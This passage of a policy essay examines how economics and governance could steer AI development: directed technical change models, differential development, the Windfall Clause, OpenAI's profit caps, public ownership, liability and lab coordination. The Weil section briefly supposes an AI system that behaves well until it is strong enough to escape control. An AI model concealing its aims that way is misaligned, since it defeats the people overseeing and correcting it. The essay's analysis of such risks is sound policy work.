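The price term is the price effect. A machine is worth more if the goods it helps to make are expensive, which encourages inventions for the scarcer group. The Z / L term is the market-size effect. Designing a machine costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a million, which encourages inventions for the larger group.

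If the number of skilled workers doubles, a machine for them has twice as many potential users (the market-size effect), but those workers make more goods, so the goods get cheaper (the price effect). The outcome depends on σ, which measures how easily employers can replace one group of workers with the other. With σ = 2 and existing technology unchanged, the market-size effect multiplies the relative profit by 2 and the price effect multiplies it by 0.71, so the relative profit rises by 41%. With σ = 0.5, the price effect multiplies it by 0.25, so the relative profit halves.

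Governments influence everything in the formula through schools, taxes, immigration rules and purchases. The race models described earlier take the prize for being first as given. Models of directed technical change try to explain what determines such a prize, so researchers can use them to study how a policy might shrink it or move it to a different invention.

### A subsidy that can end

Ten years later, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied the theory to climate change. In their model, firms make goods from clean and dirty inputs, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Scientists decide each period which kind of machine to improve, and they start from the best machines that already exist. The profit from clean research divided by the profit from dirty research is

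(η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d).

- η is the chance that a research project succeeds.
- p is the price of the input.
- L is the number of workers who produce it.
- A is the average quality of its machines at the end of the previous period.
- α is the machines' share of the input's value, so 1 − α does the same job as β in the earlier formula.

The new element is A_c / A_d, the ratio of accumulated knowledge in clean technology to that in dirty technology. If clean and dirty inputs can easily replace each other, researchers prefer whichever technology is already ahead, and their work puts it further ahead.

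An invented example shows how a subsidy can reverse this. Suppose α is 1/2, the elasticity of substitution between the inputs, ε, is 3, and research succeeds equally often in both sectors. The price and market-size effects then cancel out, so the relative profit is A_c / A_d. Clean machines start with a quality of 50 and dirty ones with 100. If all the scientists work on one kind, its quality rises by 10% a year.

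Clean research is half as profitable as dirty research, so without a subsidy all the scientists work on dirty machines. After eight years, the quality of dirty machines is 214, while the quality of clean machines is still 50. A subsidy that more than doubles the profit from clean research moves all the scientists to clean machines.

| Years of subsidy | Clean quality | Dirty quality | Subsidy still needed |
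|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | Just over 100% |
| 4 | 73 | 100 | 37% |
| 7 | 97 | 100 | 3% |
| 8 | 107 | 100 | None |

After eight years, clean research pays better than dirty research even without subsidies, so the government can end them. If it ended them after seven years, scientists would go back to working on dirty machines and the gap would widen again.

Waiting makes the change more expensive. If the government starts five years later, the quality of dirty machines has reached 161, so the first year's subsidy must exceed 222% and the programme must last 13 years. The change also slows growth for a time. Output in this example is the sum of the two qualities, so it grows by 3.3% in the first year of the subsidy instead of 6.7%.

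In the example, a temporary subsidy can prevent an environmental disaster only if ε is at least 2 and the environment starts in good enough condition. If ε is between 1 and 2, the scientists still switch, but dirty production keeps growing, so the government has to intervene permanently. If ε is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and only an end to growth prevents disaster. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies, because a tax that had to both cut emissions and redirect research would be wastefully high.

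In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues extended the model to two countries and found that regulation in the richer North might be enough to avoid a global disaster, again provided that the inputs replace each other easily enough. This result bears on the argument that one country cannot act alone. An AI strategist could hope for something similar if American researchers made a safer method so good that Chinese companies adopted it to save money. Christiano's goal of a very low alignment tax follows the same logic.

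### What fuel prices did to car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tested the theory on the car industry. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan. Their main analysis covers 3,412 patent holders, mostly companies, from 1986 to 2005.

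Fuel prices vary between countries mainly because taxes do, and car companies sell in different places. The researchers therefore gave each company its own fuel price, an average of national prices weighted by where it had taken out patents between 1965 and 1985. A company with two thirds of its early patents in the United States and one third in Germany would respond mostly to American prices. Because the weights were based on old patents, a company's later inventions could not affect them.

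A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. The researchers also found the path dependence that the theory predicts. A company with a 10% larger stock of past clean patents produced about 3% more new ones, and a 10% larger stock of dirty patents was associated with about 6% more new dirty ones. Companies also tended to patent the same kind of technology as other inventors in the countries where their own researchers worked.

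The evidence for an effect on dirty patents is stronger than the evidence for an effect on clean ones. Using two alternative statistical methods, Aghion and colleagues found no significant effect on clean patents with one and an effect of about 7% with the other, though they doubt that the first method's assumptions suit their data. They were also surprised to find that public research subsidies had no significant effect on clean patents. Most of that money paid for work on fuel efficiency, and patents for more efficient engines did rise with it. The study therefore supports changing prices more clearly than it supports the research subsidy in the 2012 model. It suggests that a subsidy produces more of the technology it funds, which may not be the technology the government ultimately wants.

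### Machines for workers or instead of them

In a 2020 article, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo applied the theory to AI and asked whether companies were developing "the wrong kind of AI". They argued that companies put too much effort into automating tasks and too little into technology that creates new tasks for people. In the book *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson looked at a thousand years of history and argued that new technology made most people better off only when it created demand for their work and they had enough power to claim a share of the gains.

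Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give the most developed version of the argument in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by letting workers do more. One of their hypothetical AI tools guides untrained people through aircraft repairs, so the airline no longer needs skilled mechanics. Another suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who still has to judge what to do. Their real examples include a chatbot that a Chinese delivery platform built for couriers with hearing impairments. These couriers had been getting worse reviews because they could not phone customers, and the chatbot closed the gap.

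They give several reasons why companies might neglect such tools even when the tools would be worth more. For example, some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because the company depends on their knowledge, and managers can gain by making these workers replaceable. Suppose a product earns 100, of which workers get 60 and shareholders 40. An automated process earns only 90 but lets the company pay workers 40, leaving 50 for shareholders. The company automates even though total earnings fall by 10.

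AI developers have built their businesses around selling automation and tend to keep improving it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson add that the field is "gripped by an ideological vision" in which AGI is the highest goal. If so, the direction of AI research depends on beliefs as well as profits, and a subsidy might change it less than the formula implies. They admit that their evidence on how much AI work goes into automation is anecdotal.

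Joshua Gans, in the blog post *wtf is pro worker ai*, replies that their definition contains a paradox. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability may lower its price. Universal schooling did that to reading and writing, yet nobody calls it bad for workers. He also thinks they never identify exactly what the market fails to price. Economists favoured action on fossil fuels because nobody paid for the pollution, but he sees the paper's policies as a "laundry list" with no clear link to a cause. The example of the replaceable workers does describe a specific failure, but it justifies only some of their nine proposals.

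In slides for a 2022 talk, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz urged economists not to be fatalistic about technological progress, because it is "(for now, at least) driven by human decisions". The latest version of their paper *Steering Technological Progress* (2026) compares steering with taxing the winners and paying the losers. They conclude that the worse a country's safety net, the more it gains from steering technology towards better-paid work.

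As AI lowers the value of labour, steering technology at first becomes more useful, but past a certain point redistribution works better. For example, a technology that raises wages by 10% would give someone earning $50,000 another $5,000. If AI had already cut that wage to $5,000, the same technology would add only $500, and a payment from the owners of the machines could do far more. Korinek and Stiglitz think steering should then aim less at productive work and more at human well-being.

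Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson doubt that AGI is close. They expect AI to be better at helping experts than at replacing them because it is not reliable enough to work alone. That expectation has become harder to defend in 2026, as AI agents have taken on longer jobs without supervision. If the expectation is wrong, the threshold that Korinek and Stiglitz describe may arrive before a programme of pro-worker research has had time to produce results.

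### Defence before attack

People in AI safety separately developed a theory of how to direct technological development. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Because the order in which inventions arrive can matter more than when they arrive, the proposal does not require deciding whether technology is good or bad overall.

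For example, suppose that at the present pace AI able to design a deadly virus will arrive in four years, and air filters and vaccines able to stop an outbreak will arrive in six. People would then be exposed for two years. If governments move some researchers from the AI to the defences, so that both take five years, the gap disappears. If they instead halve the speed of both projects, the gap doubles to four years. A general slowdown would still give people more time to prepare in other ways, but it would not by itself make the defences arrive first.

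In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a more optimistic name, d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wanted inventors to develop technologies faster if they make attacks harder, as vaccines, secure software and tools for checking information do, without giving one authority control over everyone else. The preference for decentralisation is a political addition to Bostrom's idea, and it rules out some defences that might work, such as a state that monitors every laboratory.

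In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) recalls the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 objection to all such plans, which was that the dangerous techniques are often the useful ones, so nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen accepts much of this but thinks that the order of development also matters, since a missile shield means something quite different if it comes before the missiles. He adds that no ordering helps if someone finds a cheap way to cause a catastrophe against which no defence works. The only protection in that case is to hold back the research that leads to it.

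Nielsen also argues that an AI that obeys its users perfectly gives great power to whoever uses it, including a doomsday cult. Alignment research that makes powerful AI more obedient therefore reduces the risk that the AI escapes control but may increase the risk of misuse. Anyone who wants to favour "safety" technology has to specify which danger it reduces.

The economists' and safety researchers' ideas complement each other. The safety researchers' principle of differential technological development is a guide to which inventions should come first, but it offers little explanation of why a company would work on them. The economists' theory of directed technical change explains what would lead a company to do so, and why starting early is worth more than starting late. Safety researchers can also answer Gans's complaint more easily than the labour economists can, because AI developers do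 not pay for the harm they cause to outsiders, which is the same kind of market failure as pollution.

### One model, many uses

A government can tax the climate harm from petrol without knowing how engines work, because each litre releases a known amount of carbon. Dangerous AI has no comparable unit. Computing power is easy to measure, but a tax on it falls equally on a model that designs vaccines and one that designs weapons, and often the same model can do both. Liability for actual accidents targets harm more precisely, but it applies only after the harm is done, which is too late for a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

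General-purpose models are also a problem for the subsidy. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson concede that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology" and describe it as a different vision for using existing technology. In the 2012 model, research on clean machines does not improve dirty ones, although the authors say their results can hold with some spillover. Suppose that in the clean-energy example every 10% improvement in clean machines also improves dirty ones by 5%. Clean machines then need 15 years of subsidy instead of eight to catch up, and by that time dirty machines have more than doubled in quality. This would be a setback for reducing pollution, but it could defeat the purpose of an AI subsidy if the danger depends on what the most capable system can do and not on how many people use it.

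Policy can therefore influence products more easily than the models underneath them. A hospital can choose an assistant for nurses over a system that replaces them, even if both run on the same model. That choice could make a difference to jobs while hardly affecting the risk that the model gets out of control. To influence that risk, a government would have to favour particular research, such as work on inspecting what a model is doing or stopping an agent that misbehaves.

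It is also doubtful that capability and safety can replace each other, as clean and dirty energy can. A customer can heat a house with either kind of energy, but a method for inspecting AI is useless without an AI to inspect. Such methods complement capable models and can make them more attractive to buyers. The theory's claim that a temporary push has a permanent effect applies best to rival ways of building the same thing, such as a type of model that is easy to inspect and one that is not. If researchers made the easily inspected type better for most jobs, companies would have a commercial reason to keep improving it.

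### Can governments be trusted to steer?

Officials might back the wrong technology or whichever company lobbied hardest, and accumulated knowledge would entrench that mistake just as it would a success. The car study contains a mild case of this, since most of the research money went to improving the old engine. Gans thinks the consequences of a technology are too hard to predict for anyone to sort good AI from bad in advance.

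One answer is that governments already steer technology, often without meaning to, through tax law for example. Suppose a worker can do a job for $100 before tax and a machine can do it for $110. With a 25% tax on wages and a 5% tax on machines, the worker costs the employer $125 and the machine $115.50, so the employer buys the machine although it uses more resources. With a 15% tax on both, the worker is cheaper, at $115 compared with $126.50. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want to correct this kind of imbalance in the American tax code, which officials could do without predicting anything about AI.

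They suggest that where officials do have to choose, the government should set a goal and give prizes to whoever meets it, as the American defence research agency DARPA has done, so that competition still determines which ideas work. They would also hire more AI experts into government and begin with health care and education, where the state is already a major customer. Public insurance pays for 43% of American health spending, which came to $4.9 trillion in 2023. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money for adopting electronic records and penalised those that did not, the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. This shows that a big buyer can get a technology adopted quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the buyer can get a better one invented.

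Research grants look much less powerful. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say that the nearly $3 billion a year that the federal government spent on AI research between 2022 and 2024 is "surely enough money to move the needle". Yet Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, roughly $800 billion, equal more than 260 years of that spending. Public money could still matter in neglected areas, where a few hundred million dollars might double the number of researchers, but it is unlikely to change the direction of the whole field when companies spend so much more.

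### Direction without a brake

The subsidy in the 2012 model works partly because the number of scientists is fixed. Everyone who moves to clean research leaves dirty research, so dirty machines stop improving. But AI companies can hire more people and buy more computers, so a grant for safety work may increase total research without reducing capability research. In Gan's race model, laboratories that did more safety work also did more capability research, which undid part of the benefit.

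A tax or liability rule does better on this point because it makes the dangerous work less profitable. In the car study, higher fuel prices reduced dirty patents and increased clean ones. Such a rule could slow the race by reducing the profit from winning, even if it set no limit on speed. Nobody knows how much it would slow AI, because there is no estimate like the 6% for any AI policy.

The other difficulty is that such a shift takes time. Clean car patents rose from about 10% of the number of dirty car patents in the 1980s to 60% by 2005. Rising fuel prices explain only part of that change, but it indicates how long an industry can take to change direction. AI research moves faster than car design, so a shift might take a few years instead of twenty. If powerful AI is only 18 months away, as in Gan's example, even a few years would be too slow unless something else delayed powerful AI.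 Buterin reached a similar view in a January 2025 follow-up essay, where he considered what to do if d/acc could not build defences quickly enough. He suggested legal liability first and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

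## Which safety proposals would change who builds AI and for whose profit?

Taxes and research grants leave the same companies building AI for the same shareholders. Some reformers want to limit what the winner of the race may keep, reduce the number of developers, give the public a share of the companies, or change the companies' business rules. These reformers differ over whether they mainly fear a catastrophe or corporate power, and a measure that reduces one danger can increase the other.

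### Giving away a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that AI companies promise part of any extremely large future profits to humanity, which would limit how much they keep. They would make the promise before any company has a serious prospect of earning such profits. The share would rise in steps, like an income tax, but the brackets would depend on the company's profit relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

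Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share donated | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company owes $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. The promise costs much less when the company signs it. If the company has a 1% chance of such profits and would then owe the same amount every year forever, the promise costs about $649 million in 2019, with future payments discounted at 10% a year. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this with the $414 million that the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. The comparison makes the clause look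 more expensive than it is, because the $649 million covers all future payments and the $414 million covers a single year.

They also use the low starting cost to answer the worry that directors may not legally give away so much of the shareholders' money. American courts judge such a decision by what directors knew when they made it. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, a year in which investors had valued the company at only $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, but they were still reasonable pay when Facebook granted them.

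The clause would do little to slow a race. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted it mainly to help people who lose their jobs, reduce inequality and keep society stable, although they also hoped that sharing the money internationally would make countries less hostile. They deliberately left companies a reason to keep earning more, so even a company whose profits reached 15% of gross world product would keep about 71% of them. Because the money would go to humanity in general, the clause would make losing easier to accept for a team that cares about humanity, but it would do almost nothing for a losing company's shareholders.

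O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing such profits might be better, but the clause needs only a company's consent and can send money across borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) also presents the clause as a middle way for cases where taxation may not be enough. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies would find loopholes. No leading laboratory is publicly known to have signed the clause.

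### What became of OpenAI's capped profit

OpenAI had already adopted a stricter limit. When it set up its commercial arm, OpenAI (2019) capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor, and that Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits now".

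A cap changes an investor's motives only when the stake's value is near or above the cap. Suppose the $10 million stake has grown to $500 million, and a delay for safety testing would reduce its value by a fifth. The investor would lose $100 million and so has a reason to object. If the stake would be worth $3 billion without the cap, the same delay reduces that to $2.4 billion, but the investor still gets the capped $1 billion and loses nothing. So a cap removes investor pressure for growth only once AI has become enormously valuable, which may also be when it is most dangerous.

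OpenAI gave up its profit caps in 2025. It wanted to raise money on "conventional terms like others in this space". In a letter published in May (OpenAI, 2025), Altman wrote that capped profits had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Ordinary shares replaced the caps that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has 26% of the company, and *Our structure* lists roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. The foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

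An invented example shows what the Foundation gained and lost. Say that investors and employees had capped claims of $1 trillion in total.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus any extra shares |

The change probably helps the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well, but costs it a great deal if OpenAI does spectacularly well, which is the outcome the profit caps were meant for.

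Altman's explanation supports the strategists who expect competition to wear down good intentions. A company that needed hundreds of billions of dollars could not easily offer investors worse terms than its rivals. But the outcome also depended on law. OpenAI spent nearly a year negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and said these talks had helped persuade it to leave the nonprofit in control. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the nonprofit also has a veto over new model releases. This gives it real power to stop a reckless release, but the people who hold the veto are not very independent. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also to sit on the company's board, and the Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion.

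Altman wrote in his letter that OpenAI's new form, the public benefit corporation, was standard among AGI laboratories. This form puts no limit on profit. Laboratories have adopted it more widely than any other reform discussed here, and it has not stopped them from racing.

### Standing aside or joining forces

OpenAI's 2018 Charter included a promise that would reduce the number of competitors. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. In 2019 OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors got nothing.

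OpenAI's promise to stand down for a careful rival was meant to relieve the pressure that a close second puts on the leader. In the 2013 race model, a leader with a close rival takes large risks. If the rival is sure to stand down, the leader can be as careful as it likes. But OpenAI kept the decision about which rivals were careful enough. The promise also assumed one clear leader. If three labs are within two years of AGI, each may conclude that one of the others should stand aside.

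*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's April 2026 statement of how it intends to work, does not mention stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a milder commitment because the companies could compete again once they had solved the problem. Altman also promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain why the promise to step aside was left out. OpenAI has dropped that promise from its newest principles without clearly withdrawing it, since the Charter was still on its website in June 2026.

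A merger would make such a promise permanent, but two leading laboratories would have to agree on a price and satisfy antitrust officials. The most ambitious version is a single project for the whole world. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would develop advanced AI while its member states banned everyone else from doing so. The members would share the benefits, and companies could still build narrower systems. Nobody inside the consortium would need to hurry, because no lawful rival could overtake it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis left aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

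Other people call for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member countries fund together. Some of these plans resemble MAGIC, while others describe a shared research centre that would work alongside the companies. Such a centre might do valuable safety research, but if it also built frontier models, it would be one more competitor. Only the ban would end the race, and no government has adopted one.

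### The public as an owner

Public ownership entered mainstream American politics in 2026. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would use a tax to put half the shares of the largest AI companies into a public fund. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares to block harmful decisions. The President would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, including data centres and robotics, according to NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society.

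American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that companies would pay with new shares. If a company has 100 shares and issues 50 more to the government, the government owns only a third of it. To own half, the government needs 100 new shares. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

A large public stake could reduce the pressure to race even if the government cared only about money. In the two-firm example, a government that owned half of each firm would receive 50 units if both were careful, 30 if one rushed and 10 if both rushed. Rushing mostly moves sales from one of its firms to the other, so the government would vote for care at both. It would need enough votes, and the plan does include equal representation on each company's board. Competition authorities usually distrust common owners because an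 owner of both firms also gains if they stop competing on price.

That calculation assumes that the firms bear all the damage from their accidents. An owner living on dividends may ignore damage that outsiders bear. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who share the senator's aims but not his method, raise a similar objection in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They argue that a government with trillions of dollars in AI stock would want to clear away regulations and encourage people to use AI even where it was unsuitable. Their example is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They say that this has not made the companies greener, and that the government's dependence on them has held back its own climate policy. Senator Sanders's plan to pay every American more than $1,000 a year could create a similar dependence. The payments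 would take 5% of the fund's estimated $7 trillion value, or $350 billion, each year, and voters would notice if a safety delay reduced them.

The companies might not have profits to share in any case. Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to make its payments, and it would lose votes with every sale.

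The companies and the Trump administration have discussed smaller stakes. American Action Forum traces the talks to an April 2026 OpenAI policy document proposing a Public Wealth Fund to share AI's growth with the public. In July, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) carried a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% and suggested that its American rivals do the same. Fortune (2026) noted in June that the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with its shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the equity into Trump Accounts. In October, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) quoted the President as saying "I might. Maybe I could do that" when asked about stakes in the two companies.

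A 5% stake would give the government an interest in AI profits without enough votes to slow anyone down. That could be worse for safety than no stake at all. Nathan Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI's billionaires are open to public ownership because they expect to get more back in favourable policies than they give up in stock.

Full nationalization would give the state control as well as profit. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave to oligarchs. Alex Karp, the head of the defence contractor Palantir, warned other executives in June that people who wanted to nationalize the laboratories had "the momentum". Ma (2026) reported that David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, opposed the senator's bill but admitted that it appealed even to some conservatives. In R Street Institute's *The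 United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues against public control in general and observes that every major technological revolution has produced similar calls.

If one owner controlled all the American laboratories, they would no longer need to race one another. But foreign governments might see a nationalized AI industry as the start of a state race, and this could begin the cycle of mutual suspicion with China. Buying the companies would also be extremely expensive. The government can also restrain a laboratory without owning it. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order meant to keep them from foreign nationals.

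Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather have the state build its own AI. In their "AI Public Option", public institutions would run models that anyone could use, and companies would have to match them to win customers. Switzerland has gone furthest with its model Apertus. Sanders and Schneier rate it far above the leading commercial models for openness and sustainability, but say it doesn't seriously compete on performance. Because Apertus is well behind the frontier, it hardly adds to the race, but it also puts little pressure on the laboratories that are racing. A public model good enough to take their customers would need much more money, and the state might have to join the race to build it.

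### Changing the terms of business

A government can also leave ownership unchanged and regulate AI companies like electricity suppliers or railways. A utility must usually serve all customers on fair terms, at prices that cover its costs and a permitted profit. If a regulator allowed a laboratory to earn 10% a year on $100 billion of data centres, the laboratory would earn $10 billion a year however far ahead its models were, so most of the reward for being first would disappear. But it could earn another $10 billion a year by building another $100 billion of data centres. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this weakness of utility regulation in 1962, and it would be a particular problem in AI, where more computing power means more capable models.

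The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman draw on the same tradition in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and find that a few companies dominate several of them. A company that owns both a cloud service and a model can favour its own model over those of rivals that rent its computers. Narechania and Sitaraman would bar some companies from operating in neighbouring layers, require others to serve all customers on equal terms, and support public options.

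Separation is meant to limit the power that comes from owning several layers, but it could either intensify or ease the race. More laboratories might compete if they could rent computers on fair terms. Customers might also find it easier to switch models, which would make being first less valuable. Senator Sanders's bill would require large companies to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. Google could then no longer fund AI from its search profits, which might shrink its AI budget or leave its laboratory as dependent on impatient investors as the others are. Congress has enacted neither separation nor utility regulation for AI.

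Other critics, including Wimbish and Dayen (2026) in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, think the government can use existing laws and needs no new powers. Wimbish and Dayen suspect that talk of a slowdown has more to do with the companies' heavy spending than with safety. Someone who shares that suspicion will see a merger of laboratories, or a pause that saves them money, as a favour to the companies.

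Liability makes rushing more expensive. In the two-firm example, both firms stopped rushing once a court made each pay for the harm it caused. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only its $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. A $2 billion precaution that removed the danger would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company more than the expected loss it prevented.

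The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a small accident shows that a company was running a much larger risk, courts should add punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened. If the company in the example also has a 10% chance of such a warning accident, damages of $95 billion would add the missing $9.5 billion to its expected liability, and the precaution would pay for itself. This works only for dangers that give some warning. Courts would have no small accident to punish if an AI system behaved well until it was strong enough to escape control. People can already sue AI companies for some harms under ordinary law, but Congress has not passed a rule like Weil's.

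### Fewer developers or less concentrated power

Many safety researchers would like fewer frontier laboratories. In most race models, adding competitors makes everyone less careful. With fewer laboratories, inspectors can also watch each one more closely, and thieves have fewer places to steal a dangerous model from. If one of ten laboratories is reckless, the care taken by the other nine may not help.

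Critics of the industry see the same consolidation as the danger. Senator Sanders objects that a handful of billionaires are deciding the future of AI with almost no democratic input. Altman, one of those billionaires, writes that power over AI should be spread widely among people and that a few companies should not control superintelligence. His company is among the few, so he risks little by saying so, but his position would be hard to reconcile with only one laboratory remaining.

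A single project would have several dangers even if governments ran it:

- Whoever controlled it could use it against political opponents or other countries, and nobody else would have comparable AI with which to resist.
- No rival would be in a position to notice its mistakes, and researchers who objected to its methods would have nowhere else to do the work.
- Countries that it left out would have a strong motive to start secret projects, which could bring back the race in a less visible form.

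Comparing the risks requires numbers that nobody has. Suppose several competing laboratories have a 10% chance of losing control of AI. A single project reduces this to 4%, but adds an 8% chance that its leaders seize power permanently. If permanent tyranny is as bad as losing control, the single project is worse, at 12% compared with 10%. If tyranny is half as bad, the single project is better, because the 8% counts as 4% and the total falls to 8%. Two people could agree on every fact about racing and still disagree about MAGIC because one trusts governments less.

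The proposals affect the two dangers quite differently:

| Proposal | Pressure to race | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Little change | Spreads income but not control |
| Promise to assist a rival, or a merger | One competitor fewer | Strengthens the leader |
| MAGIC | Ends lawful competition | Puts advanced AI under one body |
| Public fund with half the shares | Could fall at all the companies together | Spreads income but gives one commission great influence |
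| Public option | Little change while it trails the frontier | Gives people an alternative |
| Separation of layers | Could rise or fall | Weakens the largest companies |
| Liability | Falls where courts can make companies pay | Little change |

The senator's fund nearly meets both sides' concerns, since it would spread the profits widely and could restrain all the laboratories together. But the seven commissioners would have a say in every major AI company, and a President with a friendly Senate would choose them. Giving some of the seats to states, courts or randomly chosen citizens would make the commission harder to capture, though it could also make it slower to act in an emergency.

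A more cautious combination would keep several laboratories but make rushing less profitable. Liability with punitive damages would make recklessness more expensive, and rules that make it easy to switch between models would reduce the value of being first. Neither measure requires anybody to trust a single developer. If smaller laboratories could not afford the insurance, though, liability would reduce the number of competitors, and a government would have to decide whether that was good or bad. The combination would also do little to restrain a foreign laboratory with no customers or property in the country. MAGIC's worldwide ban is meant to cover such a laboratory, but can do so only if the laboratory's own government agrees to enforce it.

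## Can rival laboratories agree to slow down, and does the law allow it?

The leading laboratories could slow the race without any change of owner if they agreed on a pace and kept to it. During 2026, several moved from explaining why none could slow down alone to asking for ways to coordinate a slowdown. Each company would need to know that the others were complying. American antitrust law, which protects competition, may also forbid such an agreement.

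### An offer and a petition

Recursive self-improvement is the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic's research institute, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Anthropic had not reached this point, but that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May. Four months before the essay appeared, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and they expected Anthropic to take it "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and if everyone could verify this. They thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less, because it would mainly change which company was ahead.

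On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories wanted Washington to back work between countries on tools that could control the speed of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as being for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary".

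Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording was far too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

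### September's essay and September's accord

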